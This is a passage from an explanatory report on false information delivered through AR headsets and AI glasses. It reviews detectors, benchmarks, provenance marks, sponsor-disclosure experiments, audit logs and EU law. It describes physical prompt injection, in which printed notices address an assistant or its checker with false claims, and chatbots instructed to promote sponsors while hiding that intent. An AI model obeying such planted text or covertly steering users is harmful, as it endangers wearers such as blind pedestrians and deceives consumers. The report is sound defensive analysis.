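Faster hardware would not close this gap. Software can calculate from coordinates whether a box overlaps a pedestrian, but checking whether "nut-free" is true requires interpreting the words and having information about the biscuits. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar distinction for messages passed between apps. Only another language model can interpret free text, and using one as a checker can make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that it will fail. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this kind of reliance on a language model "Pretty Please" enforcement.

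### Comparing the scene with and without virtual content

When a headset changed the labels on buildings in a model city, two of three drivers did not notice. The headset's camera, however, still had a picture of the correct labels. VIM-Sense, a detector by Xiu and Gorlatova, uses that picture as evidence:

1. The system takes two pictures of the same moment, one with the virtual content and one without, and aligns them.
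2. Text-recognition software reads the words in both.
3. The system inserts the two sets of words into a prompt.
4. A vision-language model in a data centre receives the prompt and both pictures. It describes the real scene, then the virtual content, then any effect of one on the other. Finally, it answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the virtual content could mislead or harm someone.
5. The system takes the last "Yes" or "No" in the response as its verdict.

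In one test case, virtual text changed "traces of nuts" on a food label to "traces of milk", so the correct verdict was "Yes". In the matching harmless case, virtual text changed the label to "nut ingredients", which kept the nut warning.

Xiu and Gorlatova tested VIM-Sense on 452 pairs of short videos, 241 with an attack and 211 without. They made 307 by filming pictures on a monitor, some of them AI-generated, and recorded the rest with a headset in real places. With GPT-4o as its model, VIM-Sense gave the right verdict for 88.94% of pairs. It did best when an attack replaced a phrase (95%) and worst when an attack added a misleading symbol (77%). With a small open model, accuracy was 55%, hardly better than guessing.

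The step-by-step questions contributed most to this result. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o directly whether the virtual content was manipulative, accuracy fell to 63%. Without text recognition, it fell only to 87%.

A much simpler program, which flagged a scene if too many of its original words had disappeared, was right in only 64% of the cases involving text. But it was right in 90% of the cases testing whether virtual content hid a phrase, compared with 86% for VIM-Sense, and it took about one second. It may be the better check for cases like an allergy warning hidden behind a virtual box.

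VIM-Sense took an average of 7.07 seconds after virtual content appeared. In 30 trials on a phone, where the user pressed a button to request a check, it took 7.17 seconds.

### Virtual objects that contradict each other

VIM-Sense needs a picture of the scene without virtual content, which an ordinary app may not be able to get. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, published in April 2026, tests whether models can find problems using only the view with virtual content included. It counts a scene as contradictory if at least two virtual items give incompatible information, such as an arrow pointing left beside the words "Restroom is on the right".

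The benchmark has 312 videos recorded with a Quest 3 headset, half of them contradictory. The videos cover indoor and outdoor navigation, safety inspections, a smart apartment and shopping. The researchers tested 11 models twice, once with one frame from each video and once with three. The table shows results for some of the models, using whichever number of frames gave each model the higher accuracy.

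| Model | Frames | Accuracy | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 88.1% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 86.5% | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 84.6% | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 84.0% | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 68.6% | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 59.0% | 4.3 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Extra frames helped some models but hurt others, including GPT-5, which did worse with three frames than with one. In one case that GPT-5 got wrong, a virtual arrow led to an out-of-service lift. GPT-5 identified the lift as unavailable but interpreted the arrow as pointing to another route.

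Newer models may well be more accurate than these, but even a detector with a perfect score on this test would miss a single false arrow, because the arrow contradicts no other virtual item. It would also miss an attack in which someone controls several items and makes them all agree. When two items do conflict, the detector cannot tell the wearer which one to believe.

### Using what the scene looked like earlier

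Another way to find false content is to look for changes. Chen, Andreyev and colleagues (2025) built a detector called CADAR that does this, described in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality*. "Neurosymbolic" means it combines neural networks with explicit rules and statistics.

For each video frame, AI models identify the objects in view, describe them and note how they relate to each other. CADAR converts each description into a list of numbers, z, and compares it with the average for the same object in earlier frames, c:

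D² = (z − c)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (z − c)

Σ represents how much the object's description normally varies, so D² is large when the description changes much more than usual for that object. CADAR flags the object if D² exceeds a threshold that 99% of normal observations should stay below. For example, if virtual text turns a "No parking" sign into "Free parking", the new description should be far from the old ones.

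CADAR uses simpler rules for objects that appear or disappear. It reports a removal if an important object is missing for two frames in a row, and an addition if a new object seems out of place. Because AI descriptions vary even when nothing has changed, it also smooths them using similar earlier observations. In a test on 12 videos, accuracy on altered objects fell from about 81% to 55% without this smoothing.

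Across 160 videos, CADAR identified the type of attack with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for Gemini 2.5, the next-best system. The comparison is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues scored CADAR frame by frame and the other systems once per video. Naming the type of attack is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, as VIM-Sense does. CADAR located the attack in the picture 68% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not report its delay or how often it raises false alarms on harmless virtual content.

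CADAR depends on comparing the scene with frames from before the attack. It recognised about 80% of text attacks with 11 earlier frames, but only about 55% with three. All the test videos began before the false content appeared. If a false label were already there when the wearer first looked at a packet, CADAR might treat it as normal.

### How far a pedestrian walks in seven seconds

Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, a typical adult pace, and gets a warning as soon as VIM-Sense finishes:

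distance = 1.4 × 7.07 ≈ 9.9 metres

If a virtual floor hides a step 4 metres ahead, the pedestrian reaches the step in just under three seconds, and the warning arrives about four seconds after that. Someone walking at 1 metre per second would still cover 7 metres before the warning. With GPT-5's delay of 19.3 seconds, the first pedestrian would cover 27 metres. The whole check would have to take less than 1.5 seconds to warn the first pedestrian 2 metres before the step.

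The device could instead show each virtual object only after it passes the check. That would keep false objects out of view, but a navigation arrow that appeared seven seconds late might point to a turning the pedestrian had already passed.

Wang and colleagues propose checking content in the background and alerting the wearer within seconds, which they expect to be soon enough for most important actions. This seems reasonable for a shopper comparing two packets, but it is too slow for someone walking towards a step. A rule like Arya's, checked on every frame, would suit that case better.

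### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that is right 89% of the time may still raise so many false alarms that it is unbearable to use. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is manipulated. Nobody has measured the real rate, which is probably much lower today. Suppose also that the detector is right 89% of the time on both manipulated and harmless scenes.

In 1,000 scenes, it would have an 89% chance of catching the one attack. It would also raise a false alarm on 11% of the 999 harmless scenes, or about 110 times. In general, the share of alarms that are real is:

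s p / ( s p + f (1 − p) )

Here p is the share of scenes that are manipulated, s is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless scenes it flags. With p = 0.001, s = 0.89 and f = 0.11, only about 0.8% of alarms would be real.

VIM-Sense's accuracy of 88.94% is not enough for this calculation, because it combines missed attacks and false alarms. VIM-Sense made 50 mistakes on 452 pairs. The share of harmless pairs it flagged could be anywhere from zero, if all 50 mistakes were missed attacks, to 24%, if all 50 were false alarms. The higher rate would mean about 237 false alarms in 1,000 scenes.

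Xiu and Gorlatova report the two kinds of mistake separately. They also varied the part of the prompt that described how easily the wearer could be fooled. The last column applies their results to the example above.

| Description of the wearer | Attacks caught | Harmless pairs flagged | False alarms per 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily fooled (standard version) | 215 of 241 (89%) | 24 of 211 (11%) | 114 |
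| No such statement | 212 of 241 (88%) | 41 of 211 (19%) | 194 |
| Easily fooled | 228 of 241 (95%) | 125 of 211 (59%) | 592 |

In a day with 100 scenes containing virtual content, a wearer would get about 11 false alarms from the standard version. The wearer would encounter a real attack once every ten days. Most people would soon ignore the alarms or switch them off.

The true number of false alarms could be lower, because the researchers designed many of the harmless cases to resemble attacks, and everyday virtual content may be easier to judge. VIM-Sense also runs only when virtual content appears, so "scene" here means a scene with virtual content. But if attacks are rarer than one in 1,000, an even smaller share of alarms will be real.

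The detector in this example could flag only about one harmless scene in 1,100 if half of all alarms are to be real. Proving that it met this standard would take more than 3,000 harmless test scenes, and the study had 211.

If two detectors with VIM-Sense's error rates made independent mistakes, requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms to about 13 in 1,000 scenes while still catching 80% of attacks. But similar models often fail on the same pictures, so the improvement would be smaller.

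Frequent checks can produce many false alarms even with a strict statistical threshold. *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (2025) suggests flagging any frame more than two standard deviations from normal. Its three example attacks scored between 2.9 and 6.2. But if the scores of harmless frames follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of those frames will exceed the threshold. At one check per second, that is about 80 false alarms an hour.

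### Checking a spoken claim

None of these detectors checks speech, which is the only output of most AI glasses. The survey *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) describes a common safeguard called output filtering, in which the same model or a second one examines an answer before the user receives it. These filters look for toxic or otherwise harmful language. A false answer can be dangerous without containing any, for example if the glasses tell a pedestrian at the top of a staircase that the ground is flat.

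A checker needs evidence from outside the answer to detect a plain falsehood. Suppose the glasses are about to tell a wearer with a nut allergy that a packet of biscuits contains no nuts. The checker could pick out that claim, identify the product from its barcode and look up the manufacturer's ingredient list. If the list included hazelnuts, the glasses could correct the answer before speaking. If there was no list, they could tell the wearer that they couldn't check.

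Comparing two sources works only if they are independent. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of products. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same product at most 1% of the time. If both copied from the same planted web page, the check adds nothing.

Many questions that people ask AI glasses have answers that can't be checked against a suitable record. A database may list a pharmacy's opening hours, but not whether the pavement ahead is clear or what a pharmacist has just said in another language. Checking also takes time. A wearer might accept a few extra seconds before an answer about an allergy, but not before every sentence of a translated conversation. No one appears to have published a test of such a checker on glasses or earpieces, so its error rate and delay are unknown.

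A checker would also need to inspect sound on its way to the speaker, as Arya inspects objects on their way to the display. In the attack on Quest 3 described earlier, a malicious library played its own answer over the real one. A checker that examined only the real answer would have approved it while the wearer heard something else. Lebeck and colleagues designed Arya for visual content only and leave rules for sound to future work. That work would have to find out whether there is a milder option than blocking a sound, comparable to making an object partly transparent. A checker on the phone or glasses also could not protect someone whose earbuds an attacker had taken over.

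### When the checker reads the attacker's words

A trick that fools the assistant can also fool a checker that examines the same scene. VIM-Sense can detect false virtual content but not false printed text. If an attacker puts a false "nut-free" sticker on a packet, the sticker appears in both of the pictures that VIM-Sense compares, so the system finds no difference and does not start a check.

Text planted in a scene might also influence the checker itself. VIM-Sense copies text from the scene into its model's prompt, so an instruction aimed at the checker would appear alongside the researchers' own. Xiu and Gorlatova did not test this. TaCo-Guard, the filter that blurs suspicious signs, has a similar weakness.

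Zhang and colleagues recommend marking the virtual parts of a picture. This would help a checker distinguish an app's overlay from the physical scene, but printed notices would go unmarked because they are physical.

A better safeguard is to give the checker evidence that the attacker's words cannot alter. In the staircase example, a depth sensor could detect the drop regardless of the wording on the notice, and the device could then withhold any statement that the way is flat. Many AI glasses lack a depth sensor, and it would not help check claims about allergens or prices.

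### Checks run by the operator

All of these systems rely on some component being trustworthy. For Arya, it is the operating system. The benchmark on contradictory content relies on the operating system, the cloud services and the software that assembles the final picture. These assumptions are sensible when the attacker is a malicious app, but they can fail when the attacker is the operator, who often controls all three.

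An operator that wanted to steer wearers to Harbour Grill could exclude its own recommendations from the check. It could also choose the checker's sources, set the threshold for an alarm or change the checker's instructions in an update. It might not need to do any of this, because a fact checker that had not been tampered with would still approve the true sentences about Harbour Grill.

A check by an independent company could be more useful, but it would need access to what the device shows and says. The benchmark's detector needs only the view that an ordinary app can capture, though the operator decides whether apps may capture that view and can withdraw permission. A separate phone could listen to the spoken answers without the operator's help. It would lack the photograph and stored information behind each answer, so it could check the walking time to Harbour Grill but not why the glasses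 recommended it.

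## Labels, sponsor disclosure and confirmation by the wearer

An outside checker cannot find out why the glasses recommended Harbour Grill, but the operator knows and could have the glasses tell the wearer. Safeguards that give the wearer this kind of information include labels on virtual objects, the names of sponsors, a request to confirm an important action, and a record to review later.

### Marks on virtual objects

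Rosenberg proposes that virtual products placed in a scene as advertising should glow, shimmer or otherwise look different from physical ones. heise mentions making virtual objects see-through and visibly labelling their origin. Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025), in *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion*, looked for other ideas in 151 works of fiction, where artists had used outlines, scan lines and wireframes to show that something was virtual.

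A glow shows that an object is virtual, but not who put it there. Provenance is a record of where content came from and who produced it. Wang and colleagues want the operating system to tag every object in view as either part of the physical room or created by an app.

Suppose an app displays a green "nut-free" tick beside a packet of biscuits. A provenance system could work as follows:

1. The developer signs the app and its ready-made virtual objects, and the headset checks the signatures.
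2. When the app requests the tick, the operating system records which app made the request. It cannot leave this to the app, because a malicious one could give a false name.
3. The operating system draws the mark, with the names of the app and any sponsor, on top of everything the app has drawn.

Signatures can't always show where a tick came from. If an AI model creates the tick on the spot, nobody can have signed it in advance, so the record can only identify the app. If a malicious library inside a shopping app drew the tick, the mark would carry the name of the legitimate app. Wang and colleagues suggest restricting each library to the kinds of object it has declared.

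#### Why apps must not be able to copy the mark

If an app could draw the mark itself, an attacker could put the name of a trusted food-safety organisation beside the false tick, and the safeguard would make the deception more convincing. Web browsers face a similar problem because a page can display a picture of a padlock. But the page cannot change the address in the browser's own bar, so users have at least one reliable place to look. Headset wearers may have no such place, because an app can draw almost anywhere in their view.

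The operating system could reserve a strip of the display for marks, or show them only while the wearer holds down a physical button. It could also add a pattern that the wearer chose during set-up and that apps cannot read. The system would have to keep that pattern out of screenshots, since some apps, including XR-Objects, capture the screen.

Even a genuine mark proves only where the tick came from, and the app's developer may be wrong about the biscuits. Once wearers are used to seeing marks on virtual objects, they may also trust unmarked things more, including a false sticker that somebody has put on the packet.

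### What a mark would have changed

Wang and colleagues did not test their proposals, but their four attacks on Apple Vision Pro give some idea of how well the proposals would work, because many participants already knew that what they saw was virtual. The table also includes a related proposal, a "reality" view that hides everything apps have drawn. The table's entries are predictions based on what participants did and said.

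| Attack | Mark on the virtual object | View without virtual objects | Confirmation before an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied blocks | Useful, since 22 of 26 people mistook a copy for a real block | The copies disappear | Could ask before opening the advertisement |
| Bin disguised with flowers | Little use to the 11 people who knew the flowers were virtual | The bin appears | No effect, because giving up on a task triggers no question |
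| False logos on shirts | Little use to the many who noticed and chose by the logo anyway | Both shirts are plain | Could point out the false logo before payment |
| Virtual obstacles | Little use to 20 of the 23 people who walked around them | The floor is clear | No effect, because walking triggers no question |

The reality view works best because it shows what is physically there. Some of the people who avoided the boxes worried that something real might be behind them, and a label on the boxes would not have shown whether anything was. Similarly, one participant worked out that the fruit in the filing tray was virtual but still saw the tray as a fruit basket.

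But somebody has to switch on the plain view, and none of the 26 participants suspected an attack at first when something odd happened. The headset could switch to it automatically if it recognised a place such as the top of a staircase. Someone wearing transparent glasses can take them off instead.

#### Marks and memory

People can also recognise a virtual object and later remember it as real. Petiot and colleagues describe a man who sees a virtual coffee shop that is an advertisement, knows it is virtual, and later tells a friend about it as if it existed. They reviewed five experiments on this confusion. In the four that used virtual reality, people misremembered 17% to 27% of objects. In the one that used augmented reality, with simple shapes seen through a webcam, they misremembered more than 40%, which is close to guessing. This fell to 27% when people could handle the objects.

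In three of the five experiments, people misremembered real objects as virtual more often than virtual objects as real. A wearer might therefore dismiss a real warning sign that they remember only vaguely.

Petiot and colleagues planned to show people videos of 30 everyday objects, some with an added effect such as a glow, and ask ten days later which had been virtual. When they published this plan, they knew of no study of memory confusion that had deliberately varied how virtual objects look. The case for marking virtual objects in any particular way still rests mostly on common sense.

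### Labels in speech

A spoken label takes time to hear, while a visual label can appear beside an object without delaying the wearer. At 150 words a minute, "Harbour Grill pays us to recommend it" takes about three seconds, and the recommendation itself takes about ten. Most people would accept the extra three seconds for one restaurant, but not for every answer all day. If the label comes after the recommendation, the wearer may already have stopped listening.

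Short sounds are quicker than spoken warnings, which can interfere with the speech they are about. *Everything We Hear* (2024), a proposal for warnings about misinformation in podcasts, favours auditory icons, which are sounds that resemble what they stand for. Glasses could play a rustle of paper before reading from a packet and a different sound before repeating something from a website. Wearers would have to learn these sounds and could probably remember only a few. Any app with access to the speaker could also play them, so the operating system would have to block copies.

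A label can also be part of the voice. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) proposes that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, an effect that multiplies the voice by a steady tone:

y(t) = x(t) × sin(2πft)

Here x is the original voice, f is the frequency of the tone and y is what the listener hears, a metallic voice like that of a robot in an old film. The effect adds no delay and is meant to be recognisable in any language, even in a one-second clip. If the makers of the couple in Rosenberg's hypothetical example obeyed the rule, people who heard the couple praising their new car in a coffeehouse could tell that the voices were artificial.

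The effect would be less useful to someone who has just asked a pair of glasses a question, because that person already knows a machine is answering. They need to know whether the answer comes from the packet, a website or a guess. A criminal who had taken over somebody's earbuds could also use the effect to imitate the assistant.

Written labels may not change how accurately people detect synthetic speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of 20 recordings. Some participants also saw a text label that presented the source of the audio as trustworthy. The label had no overall effect on accuracy, although people who saw it spent about 32 seconds less on each recording. Participants detected fully synthetic speech at a rate below chance. A warning label might have had a different effect.

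### Naming the sponsor

Rosenberg also wants simulated salespeople to look different from human ones, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. Two large experiments have tested similar disclosures, both with text chatbots.

#### An AI label against a statement of intent

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was the same for everyone except for its disclosure.

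| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

People noticed the AI label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. It probably failed because it added nothing to what they already knew. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly everyone who talks to AI glasses must also know they are talking to an AI.

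The fuller disclosure quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, the method it would use and its instruction to hide its goal. Participants who read this argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the disclosure mattered most. However, all three groups had a conversation presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and this alone did not prevent a 13-point shift. Merely stating that a sponsor is involved may therefore have little effect.

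#### "Sponsored" labels in a shop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
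|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the chatbot's success by 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. They removed about a seventh of the chatbot's influence, measured as its success above the 20% expected by chance, whereas the statement of intent in the political experiment removed half.

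The labelled chatbot also sold far more sponsored books than the secretive one, presumably because the secretive one had to keep its promotion subtle. An operator could therefore label its advertising honestly and still steer a large share of its customers.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one disclosure worked so much better. The "Sponsored" label may have had less effect because it is familiar and doesn't explain how the chatbot will try to persuade. Shoppers may also not mind sponsorship if the book appeals to them. The visitor looking for dinner is more like a shopper than a voter, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide to how well disclosure would work in that case.

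Naming the sponsor also doesn't tell the visitor that Anna's is better, which is what they most need to know. The glasses could instead announce, "Harbour Grill pays us. Without that, we'd suggest Anna's, two minutes away." This takes about five seconds and lets the visitor act on the disclosure. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of disclosure, and few operators would volunteer it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, which seems likely with a device they wear every day. They also point out that a company can describe its aims misleadingly, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

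### Confirmation before an action

Wang and colleagues suggest that the operating system should ask for confirmation before important actions, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. In one scenario from their workshops, a false "limited-time deal" label leads shoppers to a fraudulent payment page. The headset could pause before the payment and show the wearer that an app, not the shop, had added the label.

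The confirmation question has to come from the operating system because a compromised app could leave it out. The wearer's answer also needs protection. In the attack on HoloLens 2, malicious code could imitate the user's touch, so it might also have been able to press a virtual "Confirm" button. A press of a physical button on the frame would be harder to fake. Questions should also be rare, since someone who gets 30 a day will soon approve them without reading.

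Confirmation only works for actions that pass through the device. Glasses can interrupt a payment, but they cannot stop a wearer from eating a biscuit or stepping off a kerb. For physical actions, Wang and colleagues propose cues at the moment of risk, such as a shimmer on virtual objects near a hazard. Eighteen of their 26 participants preferred cues that depend on the situation to permanent marks on everything. One participant found constant checking tiring.

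An assistant could also ask the wearer for better evidence before giving a risky answer. For example, if a fold hid part of an ingredient list, it could ask the wearer to flatten the packet. This might prevent more harm than asking "Are you sure?", because a wearer who believed a false answer would say yes.

### Teaching wearers what to suspect

Wang and colleagues compare mixed reality to the early days of email fraud, when people first had to learn that such fraud existed. They recommend teaching people that similar deception is possible with headsets before giving them detailed tips on spotting fakes. One participant who had seen through a disguise used the same reasoning on the next. But many people who mistook a copied block for a real one made the same mistake again, so experience does not always help.

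Lessons would also have to cover sound. In *AI-Podcast Misinformation*, an experiment with 500 people, an AI-generated podcast containing false warnings about sunscreen increased mistaken beliefs roughly as much as a written article did.

Education helps less when the wearer cannot check the assistant's advice. A visitor may know that assistants can favour sponsors and still not know which restaurant is best. Wang and colleagues treat education as a supplement to technical protection, because knowing about manipulative design has only a limited effect on how well people resist it.

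### Devices that answer only on request

A device that is off cannot pick up a false sign or a planted sound. *The Pen* (Tussa and Heredia, 2026) describes a pen-shaped device that people wear behind the ear for one task and then remove. It has a camera, a microphone and a speaker. The wearer presses it to take a photograph and holds it down to ask a question, and it vibrates to indicate what it is doing.

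If someone asks 20 questions a day and the device listens for ten seconds each time, it listens for 200 seconds in total, or about 0.35% of 16 waking hours. The risk would fall by less than the listening time does, since attackers would put false signs where people tend to ask questions. But a false statement from a television would rarely end up in the assistant's memory. The wearer would also not take silence to mean that there is no danger, as they might with a device that normally gives warnings.

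Tussa and Heredia tried the device with six people for 12 to 30 minutes each. Participants felt more in control and saw taking it off as a clear end to the session. They were less sure when a session began, and one felt it had started only after pressing the device. Some photographs took several attempts. Participants were also interested in more proactive help, which would bring back some of the exposure. The study examined comfort and control and did not test false information.

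A physical switch that cuts power to the camera and microphone would give ordinary glasses a similar boundary, and malicious software could not override it. The switch would also have to disconnect the speaker to stop false speech. Neither design protects the wearer when they do ask a question. An attacker who has compromised the device may even use a button press to time a false answer.

### Sources on the phone and a log of answers

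Most AI glasses have no room to display a list of sources, but the wearer's phone does. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot that put a "Sponsored" link below answers containing advertising. The link opened an explanation of why the user was seeing the advertisement and which products the chatbot had promoted. Glasses could give a brief spoken notice and then send the same details to the phone.

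A list of links is weaker evidence for an assistant's answer than it appears to be. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six chatbots, when asked to cite their sources, gave at least one web address in 85% to 98% of answers. It also cites growing evidence that such citations often do not support the claims beside them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that the same assistant may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence. Users often do not examine the sources, according to research cited in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025).

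The phone should therefore show the evidence itself where possible. For the biscuits, it would show the photograph with the ingredient list enlarged, so the wearer can check it in a few seconds without opening a web page.

A useful log entry would contain the question as the device heard it, the photograph and location, any web pages or memories used, any payment that affected the answer, and the sound the speaker played. Recording the sound is necessary because a malicious software library can play a second answer over the real one. A wearer who suspected the restaurant advice could give an auditor the logged photograph and location to repeat the question.

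The log also needs protection from later changes. One method links each entry to the one before:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>)

Here e<sub>n</sub> is the new entry, H is a function that calculates a short fingerprint, and h<sub>n</sub> is the fingerprint of the log so far. If somebody edits an old entry, every later fingerprint changes. The wearer can detect this by keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint where the operator cannot alter it. The method cannot detect an entry that was false from the start.

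Such a log would contain pictures and speech from much of the wearer's day, including other people's. Storing it only on the phone and deleting it after a few weeks would reduce the privacy risk, though an abusive partner with access to the phone could still read it. A log also wouldn't prevent immediate injuries, such as those from a fall down the stairs.

### Wearers who cannot see the marks

Glows, labels and the reality view don't help a blind wearer, who also cannot check an answer by looking at the packet or the staircase. Even people with some sight may find visual marks confusing. *What to Distinguish and How?* (2026) examined ways of highlighting objects for people with low vision. Eight of 12 participants had trouble with outlines and solid overlays on partly hidden objects, because the highlights marked only the visible part. Icons floating above the objects were easier to tell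 apart but sometimes covered other things.

For the blind pedestrian at the top of the stairs, the most useful label could be a few spoken words. "A sign says the way is flat" takes about three seconds to say and tells the pedestrian where the claim came from, so they could then check with a cane. The assistant could add that the picture shows stairs, if it had noticed them. This relies on the model keeping track of where its information came from, which physical prompt injection disrupts.

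The device could also vibrate in one pattern when the assistant is reading text and another when it is describing the scene, which would not compete with traffic noise or conversation. A screen reader could make the log accessible, but the photographs in it would still need descriptions, preferably from a different model or a sighted person. For packaged food, a blind shopper could scan the barcode to get information from a source other than the words on the front.

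Tussa and Heredia suggest that people with visual impairments might wear a device like The Pen only when they need it, for instance while shopping or finding their way, but they did not test this. Limiting a device to answering requests is also riskier for these wearers than for sighted ones, because someone who cannot see a hole in the pavement does not know to ask about it. A compromise would be to allow unprompted warnings from a depth sensor and provide other information only when the wearer asks.

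## Laws that apply to makers, operators and attackers

Few laws require the answers from AI glasses to be correct. The closest ones prohibit acts such as breaking into a device, selling an insecure product or hiding an advertisement, and they cover false information only when it results from one of these acts. Which rules apply to a false answer therefore depends mainly on who caused it.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Except where the table notes otherwise, the percentages refer to a company's worldwide annual turnover.

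| EU law | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Makers and operators of AI systems | Applies since February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act, transparency duties | Makers and operators of AI systems | Apply since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with consumers | In force | For cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
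| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected devices and software | Reporting duties apply since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| New Product Liability Directive | Makers and importers | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 | None, but injured people can claim compensation |
| Digital Fairness Act | Any business dealing with consumers | Proposal | 6% |

### Attackers

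Connecting to a stranger's earbuds without permission is a crime in most countries, and so is hiding malicious code in someone else's app. EU members must punish unauthorised access to, or interference with, computer systems, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers similar conduct. Under these laws, a prosecutor does not have to show that the wearer heard anything false.

The notice beside the blind pedestrian's staircase is a harder case because the attacker never touches the glasses. The US act also prohibits knowingly transmitting information or a command to a computer in order to damage it, and it defines damage to include impairing the integrity of information. No court appears to have decided whether a printed notice transmits a command to a camera. If the pedestrian falls, ordinary laws against injuring people are a more reliable basis for a case.

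Proving intent would depend on the notice's wording. A notice that addresses an AI assistant and gives it a false answer has no obvious innocent purpose, but one that only describes the floor as level could be a mistake, or left over from before building work. The police would also have to find out who put the notice up, and the attacker could remove it before anyone who can see it comes to look.

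### Makers and app developers

Since August 2025, EU rules for radio equipment have required many wireless products, including wearables, to protect personal data. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers to sell connected products without known exploitable weaknesses, protect them from unauthorised access and supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness.

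Earbuds that accept a stranger's connection would clearly breach the access rule. It is less clear whether the Ray-Ban Meta signature check, which a researcher turned off, falls short of the act's requirements. The act requires makers to protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", but the researcher controlled the phone and made the change herself. The same weakness would matter more if an abusive partner had used it without the user's permission.

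It is also uncertain whether the act covers an assistant that follows instructions on printed signs. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and this behavior could qualify. But its detailed requirements deal mostly with access, data and updates, so a maker could meet all of them and still sell glasses that repeat whatever is written on a sign.

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires developers who sell apps to take reasonable care when adding other people's code. Not knowing that a library was malicious would be a poor defence for a developer who never checked it, but a careful developer could miss well-hidden malicious code and still comply.

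### Compensation for the pedestrian

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and holds makers liable for defects even if they were not careless. The pedestrian would have to prove an injury, a defect and a link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given the needs of its intended users. A company that promotes glasses to blind people therefore has to meet a higher expectation of safety than one that sells them for taking holiday photographs.

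The directive keeps the maker fully liable to the injured person when a defect and someone else's act together cause the harm, so the maker could not avoid liability just because a stranger planted the notice. The maker would also struggle to argue that nobody could have known about the weakness, since researchers have published experiments on it.

A maker's best argument against product liability might be that the glasses only supplied wrong information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. The court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. The preamble to the EU's new product liability directive also excludes information as such.

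A US court drew a similar line in 1991, when two people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after eating poisonous mushrooms. The court rejected their claim but distinguished the book from charts for pilots, which it compared to a compass. An answer about whether the way ahead is flat is more like the chart than the encyclopedia. The error also comes from the software's incorrect analysis of a photograph, whereas the newspaper accurately printed what its author had written.

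Evidence would be a practical obstacle, because the pedestrian needs the photograph and the spoken answer to show what went wrong. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but a company that has deleted the photograph for privacy reasons cannot produce it. Without a log, the case might depend on the pedestrian's memory of the spoken answer.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for purely financial loss, so the visitor who overpaid at Harbour Grill could not claim.

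### Operators that hide a payment

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans secret payments for restaurant recommendations. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the directive. Its explanatory memorandum describes the current law as covering misleading omissions by any business that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based. The trade site Net Influencer notes that the directive also prohibits hidden advertising by influencers.

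The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is answering a consumer's online search without disclosing that a business has paid for a higher ranking. A spoken request for a good dinner nearby seems to count as such a search, though no court appears to have applied the rule to AI glasses. If the rule applies, a regulator would not have to prove that the operator meant to mislead anyone or that the visitor lost money.

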